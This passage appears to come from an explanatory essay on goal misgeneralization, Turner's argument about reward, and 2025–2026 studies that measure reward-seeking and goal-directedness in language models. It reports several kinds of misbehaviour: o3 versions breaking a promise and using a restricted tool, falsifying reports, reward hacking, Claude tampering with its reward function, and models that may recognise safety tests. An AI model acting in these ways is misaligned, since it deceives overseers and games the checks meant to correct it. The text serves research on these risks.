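p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d)·η(d)

The first sum averages, over possible goals R, the probability that an agent pursuing that goal would take the path. The second averages it over policies d that follow fixed rules without optimizing for anything. In both, η is the weight given to each goal or policy before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new setting is low but p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

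Suppose a path through a maze has ten junctions with two choices each. An agent heading for the top-right corner would make each choice correctly 95% of the time, so it would take this path with probability about 0.6. If that goal has a weight of 1%, it contributes 0.006 to p_agt. A policy that chose at random would take the path with probability of only 0.001, so the goal explains the path better. But if a fixed routine that makes exactly these ten choices also has a weight of 1%, it contributes 0.01 to p_dev and becomes the better explanation. Testing in many different mazes helps because a fixed list of turns would soon fail, but a general rule such as "keep going up and right" could keep working, and it is hard to say how such a rule differs from a goal.

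Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities only for a small grid. For the other games, they looked for a simple goal that fitted the agent's behaviour. Further tests of the CoinRun agent favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". They also found that the policy had learned to go in a direction, while the value function had learned to assign high value to a place. The agent may therefore have had no single learned goal.

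### Turner's argument about reward

Researchers disagree about whether RL tends to produce models that pursue the reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it generally does not. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers to skip the task and get the reward rather than do the task and get no reward.

His argument starts from what a reward does during training. In the policy gradient given earlier, R(y) multiplies the update to the network's parameters, and the policy doesn't need to receive or represent that number. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens the computations that recognize rubbish and put it away. If the robot later learns about the button,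 it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any tendency to seek it.

Turner argues that although RL selects for high reward, it need not produce agents that seek reward. He points out that evolution did not make people care mainly about reproducing, a comparison Scott Alexander later applied to prediction. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only when it reaches a red object, training favors a preference for red objects as much as a preference for reward. In CoinRun, for example, the trained agent pursued neither the coin nor the reward.

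Turner also considers theorems proving that some RL algorithms converge on the highest-reward policy. These theorems assume that the algorithm takes every possible situation into account, including those in which the agent takes control of its own reward. A real agent that never tries this gets no reward for it, so training doesn't reinforce the behavior.

He concluded that developers should think of reward as a tool for shaping a network rather than a description of the goals the network will have. He limited the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and acknowledged that he had not worked out what changes when RL starts from a pretrained language model.

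### Objections and a partial retreat

Some critics thought Turner was attacking a view few researchers held. Others found the title ambiguous, because the training algorithm and the trained policy can have different targets. *Two notions of a goal*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that guides its learning. These are easier to tell apart in a model whose training has ended, because it acts without learning, than in a person, who does both at the same time.

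The most serious objection is that language models learn about rewards before RL begins, from training text about RL, graders and tests. A model can therefore write "the grader probably checks for this" early in RL training, act on it, earn a reward and become more likely to reason that way again. In a later essay, Turner accepts this point and withdraws his argument that an agent would not know about reward early enough to learn to pursue it. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

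He rejects another common objection, that reward hacking by language models has already proved him wrong. He argues that in almost all reward hacking by current models, the model finds an unintended way to satisfy a task's checks rather than trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward, in which Claude changed the reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

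A model's writing "to get higher reward, I should do this" is also inconclusive, because the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Turner therefore said his prediction would be wrong if ordinary RL produced a system that met two conditions. Across varied situations, the system would have to choose reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

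The last condition makes the prediction narrower than his definition of a reward optimizer. A model could have its grader's approval as its only goal and still never tamper with anything, because doing what the grader rewards is usually the easiest way to get that approval.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this less dramatic possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be whatever scores the model in training or testing, or monitors it in use. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for another purpose.

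When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers. To tell them apart, the researchers needed the model to believe that the grader's rewards differed from what the developers wanted. They fine-tuned it on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that presented this difference as fact. Describing the difference in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

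They made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other read the reverse. If f is the use of list comprehensions, the measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't − rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't

If the documents simply make list comprehensions more likely in general, both copies will use them more often and the gap will stay near zero. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in favour of the grader.

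Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an RL run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, tended to grow as RL went on. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others, but the comparison suggests that RL made these models more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions or authority in general.

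They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not complete its task without it. One copy had learned that graders reward completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward completing the task | Believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
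|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that graders reward completing the task. The early version kept its promise much more often after reading either set than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. That effect can't explain the difference between the two columns. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

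These results fit Turner's revised view better than his original one. When the late version believed that graders reward honesty, it usually left the task unfinished, even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. But the model did not try to interfere with the grader, so the experiment doesn't meet his test. It also provides little direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

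### How reward hacking spreads

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, stresses that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may reward hack by repeating one learned trick whenever a test is difficult, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that graders reward good behaviour.

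Learning tricks for passing tests can nevertheless lead a model to favour what it believes graders want. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained two open models to hack rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original model and 86 points in the reward-hacking version. The difference between versions was much smaller for Kimi K2.5, in which Redwood thought the reward-hacking habit was weaker. The reward-hacking gpt-oss model had therefore learned more than tricks for passing tests, since its choice of programming style now depended heavily on what it believed graders wanted.

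Højmark and colleagues also cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic. In that study, training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those used in training. Their explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

The same study is one of several that tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. When training rewards a shortcut that the prompt forbids, the model learns that ignoring instructions is rewarded. Allowing the shortcut in the prompt lets the model earn the same reward while following instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still produce undesirable behaviour in other settings.

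Penalizing bad behaviour when it appears may not remove reward-seeking, because the penalty may change only what the model believes graders want in that situation. A good score on a safety test is also weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model recognizes the test.

### Measuring how strongly a model pursues a goal

The experiments on graders test which of two parties a model follows, while other research measures how fully a model pursues a goal it has been given. A low score on a task doesn't settle this, because the model may lack the necessary skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities toward a goal.

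The evaluation uses tasks that require a model to combine several abilities. Suppose tests of each separate ability imply that a model could succeed 90% of the time if it used them all fully, but it succeeds only 60% of the time. The missing 30 points count as a lack of goal-directedness. A weaker model that succeeds 40% of the time counts as fully goal-directed if that is all its abilities allow. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

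The same distinction appeared in the Codex experiment, where the model, after seeing buggy examples, wrote worse code than it was able to. But a model that falls short on a combined task may simply lack the skill of combining abilities over many steps. The experiments on chains of algebra problems suggested that this can be a skill in itself, and separate tests of each ability would not measure it.

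*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from inside the network. The study first tested an agent's basic abilities, then changed its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it had to reach an intermediate goal first. It did worse as tasks became harder. Objects that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task also affected its behaviour, though an agent that represented its goal accurately and acted only on that goal would have ignored them.

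The researchers also trained probes, small models for reading particular information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned in writing. Probes can help distinguish an agent that has lost track of its goal from one that still represents the goal but can't reach it. However, the agent may not use the information a probe reads when it makes decisions. To find out, researchers have to change the information and see whether the agent acts differently, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders.
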